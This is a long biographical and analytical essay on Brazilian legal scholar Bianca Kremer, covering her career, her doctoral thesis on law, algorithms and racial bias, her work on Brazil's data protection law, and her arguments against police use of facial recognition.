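# Bianca Kremer: career and work on data protection and algorithmic racism

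## Legal education and early work, 2007–2020

Bianca Kremer is a Brazilian legal scholar who studies how automated systems treat Black people and what data protection law can do about it. She is known for arguing that Brazil needs legislation to protect minorities from such systems and open the systems to scrutiny, a position Ricci and Torres (2022) presented when introducing an interview with her. She is also known for her seat on the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which listed her among its members for non-profit civil society (CGI.br, 2024).

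### Rio de Janeiro, Niterói and Leiden

Most of the record of Kremer's early years is the CV she wrote and filed when she stood for the committee (Kremer, 2023). It is a good source for dates, posts and titles, but less reliable for the arguments in the texts it lists.

Kremer studied law at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ) from 2007 to 2013. As a volunteer research assistant, she worked on constitutional amendments, then adoption law, and then, in 2011 and 2012, domestic and sexual violence against women. That last project, under Ana Lucia Sabadell, used feminist legal theory to examine how Brazilian legislators and lawyers handled such violence. Her final paper was about how the Maria da Penha Law, the 2006 statute on domestic violence, affects a victim's employment contract. The law lets a judge keep a woman's job open for up to six months while she has to stay away from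 work, but it does not specify who pays her in the meantime.

Between 2014 and 2016 she took a master's in constitutional law at the Fluminense Federal University (UFF) in Niterói. Her dissertation, *Jurisdição em tempos de decisionismo*, belongs to a Brazilian debate about "decisionism", the critics' term for judges settling cases by their own convictions and finding the legal reasons afterwards. In 2014 she and M. G. R. Garau gave a conference paper on the judicial formula "I decide according to my conscience", which they called a "(dis)service to democracy" in the title. A 2015 paper discussed Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who held that a legal rule is a frame that allows several readings, among which the judge chooses by an act of will. None of these titles refers to automated decisions, her later interest, which also raise the question of what binds the decision-maker.

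She continued to work on gender during her master's. In 2015 and 2016 she presented papers on the female body as a place where identity forms, and on Article 13 of the Civil Code, which limits what people may do with their own bodies. The article is in the Code's chapter on personality rights, the rights a person has in her body, name, image and private life. These rights are relevant to her later work because Brazilian civil lawyers place data protection among them.

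Kremer began working on data protection in 2016, starting with children's rights. With a grant from the Coimbra Group, an association of European universities, she was a visiting fellow at the Center for Law and Digital Technologies in Leiden, Netherlands. Her CV lists a 180-hour course there on children's rights in the digital world, and a talk to doctoral students on whether and how children can consent to the use of their data under Brazilian legislation and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The European Union had just approved its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Brazil had no equivalent, only scattered rules in its consumer code, credit-records law and 2014 internet statute.

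She began her doctorate at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) the same year, under Maria Celina Bodin de Moraes, with Caitlin Mulholland as co-supervisor. She completed it in 2021 with a thesis on law, algorithms and race.

### Early posts

Like many Brazilian academics without a permanent chair, Kremer held several temporary posts in these years. She taught civil and private international law as a substitute professor at UFRJ in 2015 and 2016. From August 2017 to December 2018 she was a researcher at the Institute for Technology and Society (ITS Rio), on a project about public-interest uses of blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers so that no single party can secretly change it. She co-wrote the project's framework, and about twenty people signed the resulting report in 2019. Her visiting post at Ipea, the federal government's economic research institute,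 overlapped with the end of her time at ITS Rio.

Kremer's steadiest post was at UFF, where she reports coming first in the 2018 competitive examination for substitute professor of private law. She stayed for two years. At first she taught the standard subjects of contracts, inheritance and the foundations of private law, but from August 2019 her courses included one on the new data protection law and another on personality rights. At PUC-Rio she joined Legalite, a research group on law and new technologies that Mulholland coordinated, and taught the classes on sensitive data and children's data in a short course on the data protection law. In 2019 she also took the 50-hour course of Brazil's School of Internet Governance.

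From January 2020 to January 2021 she was academic coordinator of the Dannemann Siemsen institute, where she planned courses, arranged partnerships with universities, courts and businesses, and wrote on intellectual property and new technologies. Her short articles from 2020 cover contracts under Covid-19 and patents in the factory as well as data, so her publications that year were not solely about race and algorithms.

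### What the data protection law provides

Brazil's General Data Protection Law, the LGPD (Law 13.709), dates from August 2018. It covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, and classes some of this data as sensitive. Mulholland (2021) quotes the list of sensitive data in *Responsabilidade civil por danos causados pela violação de dados sensíveis*: racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion, membership of a union or of a religious, philosophical or political organisation, health, sex life, and genetic or biometric data.

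An organisation needs one of the statute's legal grounds to process any of this data. The best known is consent, which must be free, informed and unambiguous. For ordinary data, Article 7 adds others, including a legal obligation, the performance of a contract, the organisation's legitimate interests and the protection of credit. Article 11 allows fewer grounds for sensitive data. Consent must then also be specific and stand out from the surrounding text, and an organisation cannot rely on legitimate interests or the protection of credit. It can still often process sensitive data without consent. The state, for instance, can do so to carry out a public policy. Mulholland objects that the legislature here put public interests above a person's fundamental rights before any actual case arose.

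Two further provisions deal with discrimination by name. The non-discrimination principle in Article 6, item IX, prohibits processing data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. Article 20 gives people the right to request review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions that profile them as workers, consumers or borrowers. The organisation must explain its criteria on request but can withhold trade secrets. If it does, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, may audit the system for discrimination. The 2018 text provided for review by a natural person, but a 2019 amendment removed those words, so the review may in principle also be automated. In *Tutela antidiscriminatória na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, Morales (2022) expected organisations and individuals to rely at first on the specific anti-discrimination provisions because these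 offer practical guidance, although equality is among the foundations of the whole statute.

These rules can miss racial discrimination when a model never uses race as a variable. A lender's model might score applicants on postcode, shopping habits and type of phone. In a city where Black and white people live apart, postcode alone reveals a good deal about race, so the model may turn Black applicants down more often. None of its inputs is on the list of sensitive data, so the lender can rely on the protection of credit as its legal basis and need not ask for consent. Because the model's purpose is to predict default, it also has no discriminatory purpose on a literal reading of Article 6. A rejected applicant can ask for review under Article 20, but she sees only her own refusal, and the pattern is visible only across thousands of refusals.

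Mulholland avoids the literal reading by arguing that data can be sensitive because of its use as well as its content. She quotes the data protection scholar Danilo Doneda, who holds that a piece of data is not dangerous in itself, though its use may be. Her best evidence is a University of Cambridge study which found that Facebook "likes", though individually trivial, reliably indicated a user's race, sexual orientation and political leanings. She also reads the non-discrimination principle broadly, as covering any use of data, sensitive or not, that leads to inequitable results. On that reading, the lender could violate the principle even if it had good intentions.

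The statute gives this reading some support, because Article 11 extends the stricter rules to any processing that reveals sensitive data and may harm the person. But a company's lawyer would argue that a credit model does not "reveal" race if it never outputs a race and nobody at the company looks for one, and the word "purposes" in Article 6 supports that argument.

The LGPD also leaves a large gap because it does not govern data processing done exclusively for public security or criminal investigation. Congress left that processing to a separate statute, which must respect due process and the LGPD's general principles (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei 13709*, 2018). Police use of facial recognition falls largely into this gap, and Kremer spoke on that technology in the lower house of Congress in 2020.

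### Towards race and data

Kremer signed her doctoral thesis, *Direito e tecnologia em perspectiva amefricana* (2021), with her last surname, Corrêa. In the introduction, she dates her first unease about her research problem to her stay in Leiden. Back in Brazil, her reading in law and technology coincided with what she calls an intense process of racial literacy, in and out of the classroom, and she took part in Black movement actions. She credits Thula Pires, a law professor at PUC-Rio, with teaching her about race and introducing her to the work of Lélia Gonzalez, the Black Brazilian thinker and activist.

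The courses listed in her CV support this. In 2017 she took a short course on ethnic and racial relations in Brazil, and in 2018 she enrolled in a 360-hour specialisation in African and Afro-Brazilian history and culture. She had already addressed race in 2014, when she gave a talk on the 1831 law against the slave trade and, with Tayssa Botelho, presented a paper on the legal position of enslaved people in the nineteenth century, inspired by a song by Chico Buarque and João Bosco. After Leiden, her focus shifted from race in legal history to race in the present.

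News from abroad pushed the same way. Corrêa recalls three cases:

- Reporters at ProPublica showed in 2016 that COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, treated Black defendants worse. She summarises the finding as higher scores for ethnic minorities. The more telling result concerned errors: among people who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label, and the questionnaire behind the score did not ask about race.
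- Joy Buolamwini, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that face-detection software could not see her until she put on a white mask.
- FaceApp, a photo application, had a "hot" filter that lightened people's skin. The company apologised and blamed a side effect of its neural network.

Each is a case of algorithmic racism, in which automated systems produce or deepen racial inequality, and COMPAS does so without using race as a variable. Kremer writes that people trained in constitutional and private law had come to need to study how technology affects rights tied to a person's existence.

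Kremer's earliest publication to connect race and the internet began as a 2017 talk at the Federal University of Minas Gerais. It appeared in 2019 as a chapter, *A mulher negra como não ser no ambiente cibernético* ("The Black woman as non-being in the cybernetic environment"), in a collection on resisting colonial ways of thinking. The talk's longer title described a decolonial account of how biopolitics interferes with Black women's bodies and subjectivities. Biopolitics is Michel Foucault's term for power that works by managing the life and bodies of a population. Decolonial writers hold that the hierarchies of colonial rule outlived the colonies. Kremer had already used the biopolitical frame in her 2015 paper on the female body, and she now applied it to Black women online. She used the idea of non-being again in her thesis, whose abstract refers to violence in a "zone of non-being",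 an expression that goes back to Frantz Fanon, the Martinican psychiatrist and theorist of colonialism.

In 2020 Kremer and Mulholland published a chapter on civil liability for harm caused by violating the principle of equality in the processing of personal data. It appeared in *O Direito Civil na Era da Inteligência Artificial*, a large collection edited by Tepedino and Silva. Civil liability is the duty to compensate, and the LGPD imposes it on organisations that cause damage by breaking data protection law. In cases of algorithmic discrimination, it matters a great deal whether that liability depends on fault, a question Mulholland takes up in her separate work on sensitive data. If it does, someone denied a loan or an insurance policy because of a score may have to show that the company was careless, even though the company holds most of the evidence. The LGPD does, however, allow a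 judge to shift the burden of proof. If liability is strict, the person has to show only damage, a breach and the link between them.

Mulholland gives examples of the harm in that work. American insurers used public records about victims of domestic violence and, as a result, classed the women as people who should not get life, health or disability cover. Some banks began calling in a customer's loans after learning that the customer had had a stroke. Neither case is about race, but as in the lending example, information that an organisation gathers in one setting shuts people out in another.

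The same collection has a chapter by Thiago Junqueira on automated decisions in private insurance and racial discrimination under the LGPD, so Kremer was not the only Brazilian civil lawyer connecting data protection with racial discrimination by 2020. That year she also wrote a chapter, for a volume of Mulholland's, on the LGPD's "processing agents", the organisations that decide how to use personal data and those that process it on their behalf. Any claim for damages depends on identifying these agents, because the claimant needs to know whom to sue.

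Kremer wrote her third text for a wider public. The LGPD came partly into force on 18 September 2020, during the pandemic (Moro, 2022, *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*). On 1 October, Kremer published an opinion article on the legal news site Jota, *LGPD em vigor: por que racializar a proteção de dados é tão importante?* ("The LGPD in force: why is it so important to racialise data protection?"). In this Brazilian usage, to racialise a subject means to bring race into the analysis of something that others present as neutral. In September she had also taught a class at ITS Rio on artificial intelligence, race and gender.

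## The doctoral thesis on law, algorithms and race, 2021

Kremer's doctoral thesis brings together civil law, data protection and race, which she had mostly studied separately. It runs to 299 leaves, and its title means "Law and technology in Amefrican perspective: autonomy, algorithms and racial biases". The approval page is dated 31 March 2020, but this must be a mistake for 2021, because she cites web pages she consulted in January 2021. Thula Pires sat on the examining board with the two supervisors.

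### Question and method

Writing as Corrêa, she asked how biased AI systems can reproduce racism in a country still marked by colonial rule, and how much the law can do about it. She drew on legal and social theory, press reports about biased systems, and figures from bodies such as IBGE, Brazil's statistics institute, but did not test any systems herself. She considered gender, class, disability and region inseparable from the subject but left most of the work on them for later.

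The thesis has three main chapters. The first explains what she means by autonomy, race and technology. The second covers racial bias in law and in technology, with sections on surveillance, credit scoring and search engines, and then turns to regulation. The third contains her proposals and takes up 26 pages, compared with more than 200 for the other two.

Corrêa's argument starts from a similarity between law and technology. Lawyers tend to present the law as politically neutral, and technology companies benefit from a similar belief about mathematics, which few people feel able to dispute. She argues that both kinds of neutrality protect the same unstated standard, a white person who stands for people in general. She borrows Fanon's image of a line between a "zone of being" and a "zone of non-being". People in the first zone count as fully human and have their disputes settled by rules,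 while those in the second face routine violence and have no say in what the law protects.

### Amefricanidade

Lélia Gonzalez set out the idea of amefricanidade in a 1988 article. She used the term "Amefricans" for both the descendants of Africans brought to the Americas by the slave trade and the Indigenous peoples already there. The group is defined by a shared history of colonial domination and resistance, in which its members adapted old cultures and made new ones, and not by ancestry alone. Gonzalez wanted people to interpret the region's societies from that experience instead of measuring them against Europe.

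She also offered an explanation for why racism in Brazil is hard to identify. In English-speaking colonies, she argued, racism was open because one Black ancestor made a person Black and the law kept the races apart. Spanish and Portuguese colonies had such rigid hierarchies that white people could remain dominant without formal segregation, and their descendants could praise racial mixture while little changed. Gonzalez called this *racismo por denegação*, racism by disavowal. The term comes from Freud, who used it to describe someone voicing a repressed wish while denying having it. Similarly, a society can sincerely condemn prejudice and still discriminate.

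For Corrêa, nobody needs to prove intent to find racism, because a lack of declared intent proves very little when racism normally takes the form of denial. This argument is useful to a lawyer because the LGPD's non-discrimination principle refers to discriminatory "purposes", although a court would still have to reconcile it with that wording.

She also takes from Gonzalez the idea of self-definition, that Black people should help decide what the law protects, not just be admitted to categories that others designed around themselves. She describes this as rewriting the grammar of law in *pretuguês*, Gonzalez's word for the Portuguese that Africans and their descendants reshaped in Brazil (*preto* means "black"). Part of her complaint is literally about language. Brazil had more than 11 million illiterate people aged 15 or over, and legal language excludes many others who can read.

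### What autonomy means

In Brazilian civil law, private autonomy is a person's power to regulate her own interests with legal effect. She uses it when she signs a contract, makes a will, or makes decisions about her body, name or image. She usually does so through a *negócio jurídico*, or legal transaction, which under Article 104 of the Civil Code needs capable parties, a lawful, possible and definite object, and a permitted form. Civil lawyers distinguish private autonomy from "autonomy of the will", an older phrase that emphasizes what a person inwardly wants.

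Corrêa starts from the civil-constitutional school, to which her supervisor Bodin de Moraes belongs. Its members interpret the Civil Code in light of the 1988 Constitution, especially human dignity, and put the person before property, or "being" before "having". Corrêa accepts this as progress but objects that their "person" still has no race, so the progress is limited to the zone of being.

Kremer's best historical evidence concerns Augusto Teixeira de Freitas, the jurist whom the imperial government hired in 1855 to consolidate Brazil's civil laws. He called slavery an evil that would one day end, and left it out of the text because he did not want to "stain" the civil laws with shameful provisions. He proposed to put the rules on slavery in a separate "Black Code". Brazil's general statement of civil liberty therefore did not mention enslaved people. The episode proves that the omission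 was deliberate in the 1850s, but it is weaker evidence about judges today. For them, she uses criminal cases against a funk DJ and a housing activist, and the Supreme Court's handling of prison conditions.

She then adds a second sense of autonomy from the psychoanalyst Neusa Santos Souza, who wrote in 1983 that one way of exercising autonomy is to have a discourse about oneself. Automated classification obstructs this because a company infers what kind of person someone is from their purchases, movements and searches, and acts on the inference before they have said anything. Corrêa cites a 2015 study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who analysed hundreds of thousands of card transactions. Patterns in where and when people shopped predicted their financial outcomes better than demographic data did, and the researchers suggested that people might one day prove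 their creditworthiness through their movements. Corrêa also cites the psychologist Maria Aparecida Bento's remark that poverty in Brazil has a colour. If so, a record of someone's movements around a city will often reveal something about their race.

A civil lawyer could answer that the lender has private autonomy too, and that nobody has a right to a loan. Kremer could reply with an argument from the school she criticises, whose members hold that constitutional rights apply directly between private parties. A lender would then not be free to discriminate when choosing its customers. So she needs that school's arguments more than her criticism of it suggests.

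### How bias gets into a system

Corrêa explains machine learning to lawyers with the example of a stop sign. To recognise one, a neural network gives weights to features such as the red colour and the eight sides, compares its answer with the right one, and adjusts the weights over thousands or even millions of pictures. Google's photo application was trained in the same general way, and in 2015 it labelled two Black people as gorillas. Some bias comes from the data, because a network depends on its examples, and people choose where those examples come from and who collects them.

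Designers also decide what the system is for. Kremer follows the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who calls models opinions embedded in mathematics. O'Neil gives the example of cooking for her family. She considers the ingredients, her time and her energy, and judges the meal by how much everyone enjoyed it. A cook who judged meals by cost would make different dinners from the same ingredients. Designers also choose what to leave out, since every model omits something.

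Where the designers are based also matters. Corrêa writes about Africa, where researchers founded their own machine-learning networks while foreign companies still controlled much of the digital infrastructure. She compares African technologists to the *café-com-leite*, a small child whom older children let join a game but don't count as a real player. Software built around life in California may fit badly elsewhere and can also crowd out local products.

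The last route is how companies and governments use the output. A score causes harm only when someone refuses a loan or sends a police officer because of it, and people who think of it as mathematics are less likely to challenge it. Often people do not know that a system has made a choice. In a 2013 study that she cites through O'Neil, 62% of people were unaware that Facebook selected what appeared in their news feeds.

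She gives two cases from image and web search. In 2010 Safiya Umoja Noble, an American scholar of information, typed "black girls" into Google while looking for things that might interest her nieces. The top result was a pornographic site. Noble later published a magazine article about how search results treat women, and the same month Google updated its algorithm. Pornography then no longer led the results for Black girls, but it still did for Latina and Asian women. Outsiders could not tell why either thing had happened because the algorithm is a trade secret, and Corrêa points out that the law protects that secrecy.

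The other case is Brazilian communication scholar Fernanda Carrera's study of nearly 800 pictures from three commercial image banks, which supply advertisers, newspapers and governments. When Carrera searched for "boss", most of the results were white men. Black men made up 2.78% and Black women 2.02%. The results for "secretary" were almost all women, with many more Black women than for "boss". Some pictures for "poverty" showed no sign of deprivation, such as ragged clothes or a makeshift house, and their only apparent link to the word was that the person was Black or Indigenous.

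These figures are evidence against the idea that such systems merely reflect an unequal society. According to IBGE figures in the thesis, Black people held 29.9% of management posts in Brazil, about six times their share of the "bosses" in Carrera's data. The comparison is rough because the image banks serve an international market. The percentages also do not distinguish between possible causes. Photographers may have supplied few pictures of Black bosses, someone may have labelled them badly, or the search software may have ranked them low.

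### Remedies and the limits of the LGPD

Corrêa welcomes the LGPD for drawing together the scattered earlier rules and encouraging a culture of data protection, which she calls both necessary and new. But she has doubts about what happens to any new law in Brazil. Bento uses the term "narcissistic pact" for an unspoken agreement among white Brazilians not to discuss their own part in racial inequality. Corrêa sees this pact in what she considers an old legislative trick: Congress regulates some conduct through a law that presupposes a universal legal subject, and scholars and judges then interpret the law as if race made no difference. She counts the "data subject", the person whose data the LGPD protects, among these universal figures.

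This goes too far as a criticism of the LGPD's text, which explicitly addresses racial data and discrimination. It is more persuasive about how the law works in practice. A company can obey the strict rules on racial data by not recording anyone's race, but then neither the company nor anyone else can easily check whether it refuses Black applicants more often.

Consent is another weak point. Corrêa notes that Google made cookies, the small files that let websites recognise a returning visitor, a condition of using its accounts, so anyone who objected had to go without the service. She also follows the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff in describing data collection as a one-way process in which companies take the data people leave behind. That process is hard to reconcile with the LGPD's rules on consent.

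Her remedies mostly concern how to interpret and make law. She wants jurists to give up the universal subject and to ask how race, class, gender, sexuality, disability and colonial history affect a person's real capacity to choose. She wants to reshape the legal idea of autonomy using "self-inscription", the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe's term for people writing their own account of who they are. In regulation, she calls for "racial recentring", meaning that anyone who makes rules for algorithms should treat race as central from the start. Like Noble and O'Neil, she does not believe the technology industry can regulate itself, because its income depends on the practices in question.

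The thesis gives judges and regulators general guidance more than a rule. If a lender's model relied on postcodes, for example, this guidance would favour comparing refusal rates by race over asking whether the lender meant to discriminate. It does not settle how large a gap is unlawful, who has to prove it, or what the lender must then change. By 2022 Kremer was asking more specifically for new legislation.

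### Is bias a technical error?

Many engineers would say this overstates a fault they can repair. In a 2019 passage that Freitas (2025) quotes, she and Barddal wrote that computers, unlike people, have no preferences or attitudes, so a correctly designed predictive model will be impartial. On this view, the answer to a biased system is better data and more careful testing, and existing equality law can deal with companies that neglect them.

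Corrêa argued that "design error", "side effect" and "insufficient training" are euphemisms. In her account, people do not notice that whiteness is treated as the standard, so they see each failure as an isolated accident and never ask why the failures keep harming the same people. She knew that her own term "bias" could have a similar effect. Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein had argued in *Data Feminism* that it is one of the words that can help preserve existing power, but she kept it, mainly because specialists already used it to denounce the harm.

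For some systems the engineers are largely right. A face detector ought to find every face, so everyone can agree on what counts as an error, and training it on more dark-skinned faces should reduce errors. But her question about why nobody checked earlier is still fair. Google's change to its search results also gives some support to both sides. The company could fix the problem, but it did so after public criticism and left out Latina and Asian women.

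Her side of the argument is strongest on prediction, as a simple example shows. Suppose a lender flags some applicants as risky and refuses them. Half of those it flags would default, whatever their race, and nobody else would. Among 1,000 white applicants, 100 would default, so the lender flags 200 and turns away 100 of the 900 who would have repaid, or 11%. Among 1,000 Black applicants, who have lower incomes because of past exclusion, 200 would default, so the lender flags 400 and turns away 200 of the 800 who would have repaid, or 25%. The flag is correct half the time for both groups, yet without any malfunction, a reliable Black applicant is more than twice as likely to be refused as a reliable white one. Better data might shrink the gap, but someone still has to decide which kind of equality "correctly designed" refers to, and that is a political and legal choice.

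Her case against relying on existing law is weaker. Oliveira (2025), who also treats automated profiling as a form of algorithmic racism, examines the LGPD and Brazil's planned AI rules as ways to fight structural racism, so a jurist can accept much of her diagnosis and still work with the statutes. Corrêa herself wants to use the law strategically, and she writes admiringly of Luiz Gama, a formerly enslaved Black lawyer who freed more than 500 people through the courts while slavery was still legal. Gama's career supports both sides, because he won these people's freedom under existing law but had to do it case by case, and slavery lasted until Parliament abolished it in 1888, six years after his death.

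The larger weakness is that, in the first half of the thesis, Corrêa's evidence about algorithms is mostly American (COMPAS, Buolamwini's mask, Noble's searches), while what she says about Brazil mostly concerns courts, prisons, housing and history. Even Carrera's study, the closest to the Brazilian context, used English search words. Corrêa acknowledges that Brazilian scholars had produced little on race and technology together. She relies on Gonzalez's theory to connect the American evidence to Brazil, and the theory makes it plausible that Brazilian institutions would use such systems in a racist way and deny it. But Gonzalez argued that Brazilian racism differs from the American kind, so American results cannot show how Brazilian racism works in software.

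## IDP, Coding Rights and public hearings, 2020–2023

Kremer worked more directly on Brazilian cases in the two years after her thesis than in the thesis itself. She taught digital law, advised a digital rights organisation and spoke before legislators, most often about police use of facial recognition.

### Teaching and research at IDP

Kremer began teaching at the Brazilian Institute of Education, Development and Research (IDP), a private university in Brasília, in August 2021. According to her CV, her undergraduate courses covered discrimination against minorities in the digital environment, intellectual property, and law, technology and innovation. She taught postgraduates about AI and about personality rights. In July 2022 she also taught a class in two LLM programmes, one of them on economic crime, about AI and discrimination in the production of evidence.

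At IDP's Privacy Lab, she coordinated research for the panel "LGPD in the Courts", on how judges apply Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD. *Relatório do Painel nos Tribunais* (2026), which appears to come from the same panel, dates the first edition to the law's first year in force, from October 2020 to October 2021. From the second edition on, the researchers found that judges relied more firmly on the LGPD as a ground for their decisions and disagreed about its meaning.

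Some lawyers hold that a data leak causes moral damage *in re ipsa*, meaning that the court presumes harm from the leak itself. Others want the victim to prove that she suffered, for example because someone used her details for fraud. Requiring this proof makes many claims hopeless, since people rarely find out where a fraudster got their data. Someone refused a loan because of a biased score has a similar problem of proof.

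Kremer also kept writing about ordinary data protection law. She published a chapter with Mariana Palmeira in 2021 on the data protection officer, the person who answers for an organisation's handling of data, and one with Isabella Frajhof in 2022 on sending data abroad.

### Coding Rights and the Google award

From April 2021 to August 2022, Kremer was a policy and advocacy adviser at Coding Rights, a Brazilian feminist digital rights organisation. She held the post through a fellowship on data protection and feminism, which Coding Rights ran with Internews, an international media non-profit. Her work included campaigns, public policy advocacy in Brazil and the rest of Latin America, and contact with partner organisations there and in Africa.

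Her main publication there, *WhatsApp Pay* (Koetz and Kremer, 2022), was about a service that lets people send money through the WhatsApp messaging app. Brazil's central bank approved the service on 30 March 2021, and Brazil became the second country to get it, after India. Koetz and Kremer called it the next frontier for the expansion of data monopolies. Nearly every Brazilian phone already had WhatsApp, so its owner, Facebook (now Meta), could add a record of people's payments to what it knew about their contacts and habits.

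The two researchers worked from the competition authority's case file, the company's terms of service and privacy policies, and a freedom of information request to the central bank, as described in Coding Rights' *Whatsapp Pay*. In an English summary, Koetz, Kremer and Varon wrote that the case had finally drawn the competition authorities' attention to Facebook's dominance and had exposed a need for the data protection, competition and consumer regulators to work together. That conclusion is sensible because the problems overlap. A data protection regulator can ask whether users consented, but consent means little if everyone they know uses the app and leaving it is impractical.

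In 2022 Kremer won a Google Award for Inclusion Research for a project called "Mitigating Racial Algorithmic Bias: building equitable and accountable AI in Brazil". Her CV lists the project at two institutions in Rio de Janeiro: the Center for Technology and Society at the Getulio Vargas Foundation's law school (FGV), from September 2022, and PUC-Rio's Legalite group, where she led it from 2023. In her thesis, she had criticised Google's photo and search products and argued that the industry could not regulate itself. The award meant that one of the companies she had studied was now supporting her research, though accepting it did not contradict her argument.

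### Before the legislators

Kremer first spoke on facial recognition at the Chamber of Deputies in 2020, in a debate organised by its special committee on combating racism. In 2021 she spoke at Rio de Janeiro's city council, which was debating whether to install facial recognition cameras under the Rio Luz project. Pablo Nunes, who coordinates a project that maps police use of the technology, also took part.

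Later hearings were about AI in general. In 2021 Kremer represented the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights organisations, on PL 21/20, a bill by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck to regulate AI. The Chamber passed the bill and sent it to the Senate, where a commission of jurists began drafting a replacement. She took part in the commission's public hearing in 2022.

Kremer set out her position on the bill in *Inteligência artificial e discriminação* (Costa and Kremer, 2022), an article she wrote with Ramon Costa, a doctoral student at PUC-Rio who also did research at the Privacy Lab. They credited the bill with naming non-discrimination among its principles, setting the goal of AI free of prejudice, and requiring AI systems to follow the LGPD. But they thought it was too general to protect anyone, because it did not make clear who would control these systems or who would answer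 for the harm.

They were especially worried about liability. The bill's accountability principle could be read as requiring proof of fault, even for technologies with foreseeable risks. A man the police arrested because of a false match would then have to prove that someone had been careless, while the developer could use the bill's trade secret protections to keep its methods secret.

Costa and Kremer also objected that the Chamber had approved PL 21/20 quickly and with little consultation, whereas Congress had passed Brazil's 2014 internet statute and the LGPD after long public discussion. They asked the commission of jurists to study surveillance technologies, especially facial recognition, through public debates and research based on Brazilian experience. They wanted people to have a right to human review of automated decisions, which the LGPD no longer guarantees. The commission's draft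 became the basis of Bill 2338/2023.

### The case against police facial recognition

A facial recognition system turns a face into measurements, such as the distance between the eyes, and compares them with stored ones. A phone makes one comparison, to check that the person holding it is its owner. A police camera in the street compares each passer-by with a list of wanted people, so it has far more chances to be wrong.

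Brazilian police adopted the technology quickly. Costa and Kremer cite the Igarapé Institute, a security think tank, which counted 30 cities in 16 states that used it between 2011 and 2019. After the 2020 local elections, 17 of the 26 new mayors of state capitals planned to use information technology in public security.

The two authors cite successes first. During the 2019 carnival, a camera in Salvador led police to a man wanted for homicide, and 28 cameras in Rio identified four wanted people. The authors then describe the wrongful arrests of two Black men. José Domingos Leitão, a bricklayer in Piauí, woke in the night to police shouting and kicking at his door because a program had mistaken him for the person who committed a crime in Brasília, some 1,200 kilometres away. Police in Rio state arrested the data scientist Raoni Lázaro Barbosa outside his home as a supposed militia member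 and held him for 22 days.

The article explicitly attributes Leitão's case to a facial recognition program. Its account of Barbosa's arrest mentions only a police database of wanted people, and elsewhere it lists a data scientist among those wrongly jailed after a person, rather than software, picked out a photograph. Barbosa's arrest may therefore be better evidence about how Brazilian police identify Black suspects in general than about facial recognition.

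Even a system with a low error rate can cause many wrongful stops. Suppose, for example, that a million people pass police cameras during carnival, and 50 of them are on the wanted list. The system recognises 40 of the 50, but it also wrongly matches one in a thousand of the others, or about 1,000 people. If officers stop everyone the system flags, about 1,000 of the 1,040 stops are mistakes, or 96%. Cutting the false matches to one in ten thousand would still leave about 100 wrong stops and at most 50 right ones.

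Now suppose half the crowd is Black and the system wrongly matches Black people three times as often as everyone else. Black people would suffer about 750 of the 1,000 wrong stops. Equal error rates would not necessarily remove this disparity, because the police could still put most of their cameras in Black neighbourhoods.

A later report found that more than half of the police stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil resulted from misidentifications. The report, by the federal public defenders' office and CESeC, a research centre on public security in Rio, is quoted in O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). The specialists also cited international research in which some systems' error rates were 10 to 100 times higher for certain groups.

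In addition to citing error rates, Costa and Kremer argue that when police let an algorithm pick out suspects, their old habit of suspecting Black people appears neutral. They also object that outsiders do not know what is in the contracts with suppliers, how the police build their databases or what counts as a match. For these reasons they call for a ban on facial recognition in public security, as the Coalizão Direitos na Rede did in a campaign it launched in June 2022, *Tire meu rosto da sua mira* ("Get my face out of your sights").

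They cite support from abroad, though some of it is weaker than they suggest. San Francisco and dozens of other American cities had banned the technology. Their European examples include a recommendation by two data protection bodies, a promise in the German coalition agreement and an Italian moratorium due to end in 2023, so Europe was still some way from a lasting ban.

### Gender identity as sensitive data

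The article also discusses trans people, whom such systems may misread because the software sorts faces into male and female. Brazil was already dangerous for trans people. The trans association ANTRA counted 175 murders of travestis and trans women in 2020, 41% more than the year before, and 78% of the victims were Black.

The LGPD does not mention gender identity in its list of sensitive data. Costa and Kremer give two arguments for why courts should treat it as sensitive anyway. The first is that the list includes data on a person's "sex life", which they read as wider than sexual orientation. The second relies on Article 11, which sets stricter rules for processing that reveals sensitive data. The second argument seems safer, since many trans people would object to having their identity classified as part of their sex life. However, a company could deny that its system "reveals" anything,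 as it could with a credit model.

### A ban or a better law?

Many police officers and some lawyers would prefer to regulate the technology. They can point to the homicide suspect in Salvador, and they can argue that witnesses make mistakes too. The journalist Hellen Guimarães collected several cases in which innocent Black men went to prison because someone had misidentified them from a photograph. A law could limit the cameras to serious crimes, set a strict threshold for a match, require an officer to check each match before stopping anyone, and make the police publish their errors by race. In the carnival example, a careful officer might dismiss most of the 1,000 false matches at a glance.

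Kremer's reply is partly about who bears the errors. "Even if this technology misses, it is hitting someone", she told Ricci and Torres in December 2022, adding that the people it hits belong to a well-defined group. She questioned who would benefit from the promised increase in safety. She also pointed out that Brazilian police were expanding their use of the technology without regulation or any assessment of the risks.

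This is a strong argument against what Brazil was doing, though it is less complete against a well-regulated system. Costa and Kremer predict that machines will make wrongful identifications more common, but they do not compare the error rates of cameras and witnesses or say how many innocent people the police stopped in Salvador or Rio to find their suspects. Without such figures, which the police hold, nobody can tell whether strict rules would be enough. That seems to me a better reason for a moratorium until the police publish the figures than for a permanent ban.

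In the interview, Kremer sounded less absolute than the article, which ends with a proposal to ban any AI system that involves discriminatory processes. She said her criticism was "not the use of the technology itself" but its misuse. The two positions would be compatible if the ban covered only policing and people could still unlock a phone or a bank account with their face, but she did not explicitly draw that line. She said that even private systems can expose trans people to violence. Asked about a São Paulo bill to forbid public authorities from using facial recognition, she doubted that such bills would achieve much in a political climate that favoured policing over fundamental rights.

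### The gap in the law on policing

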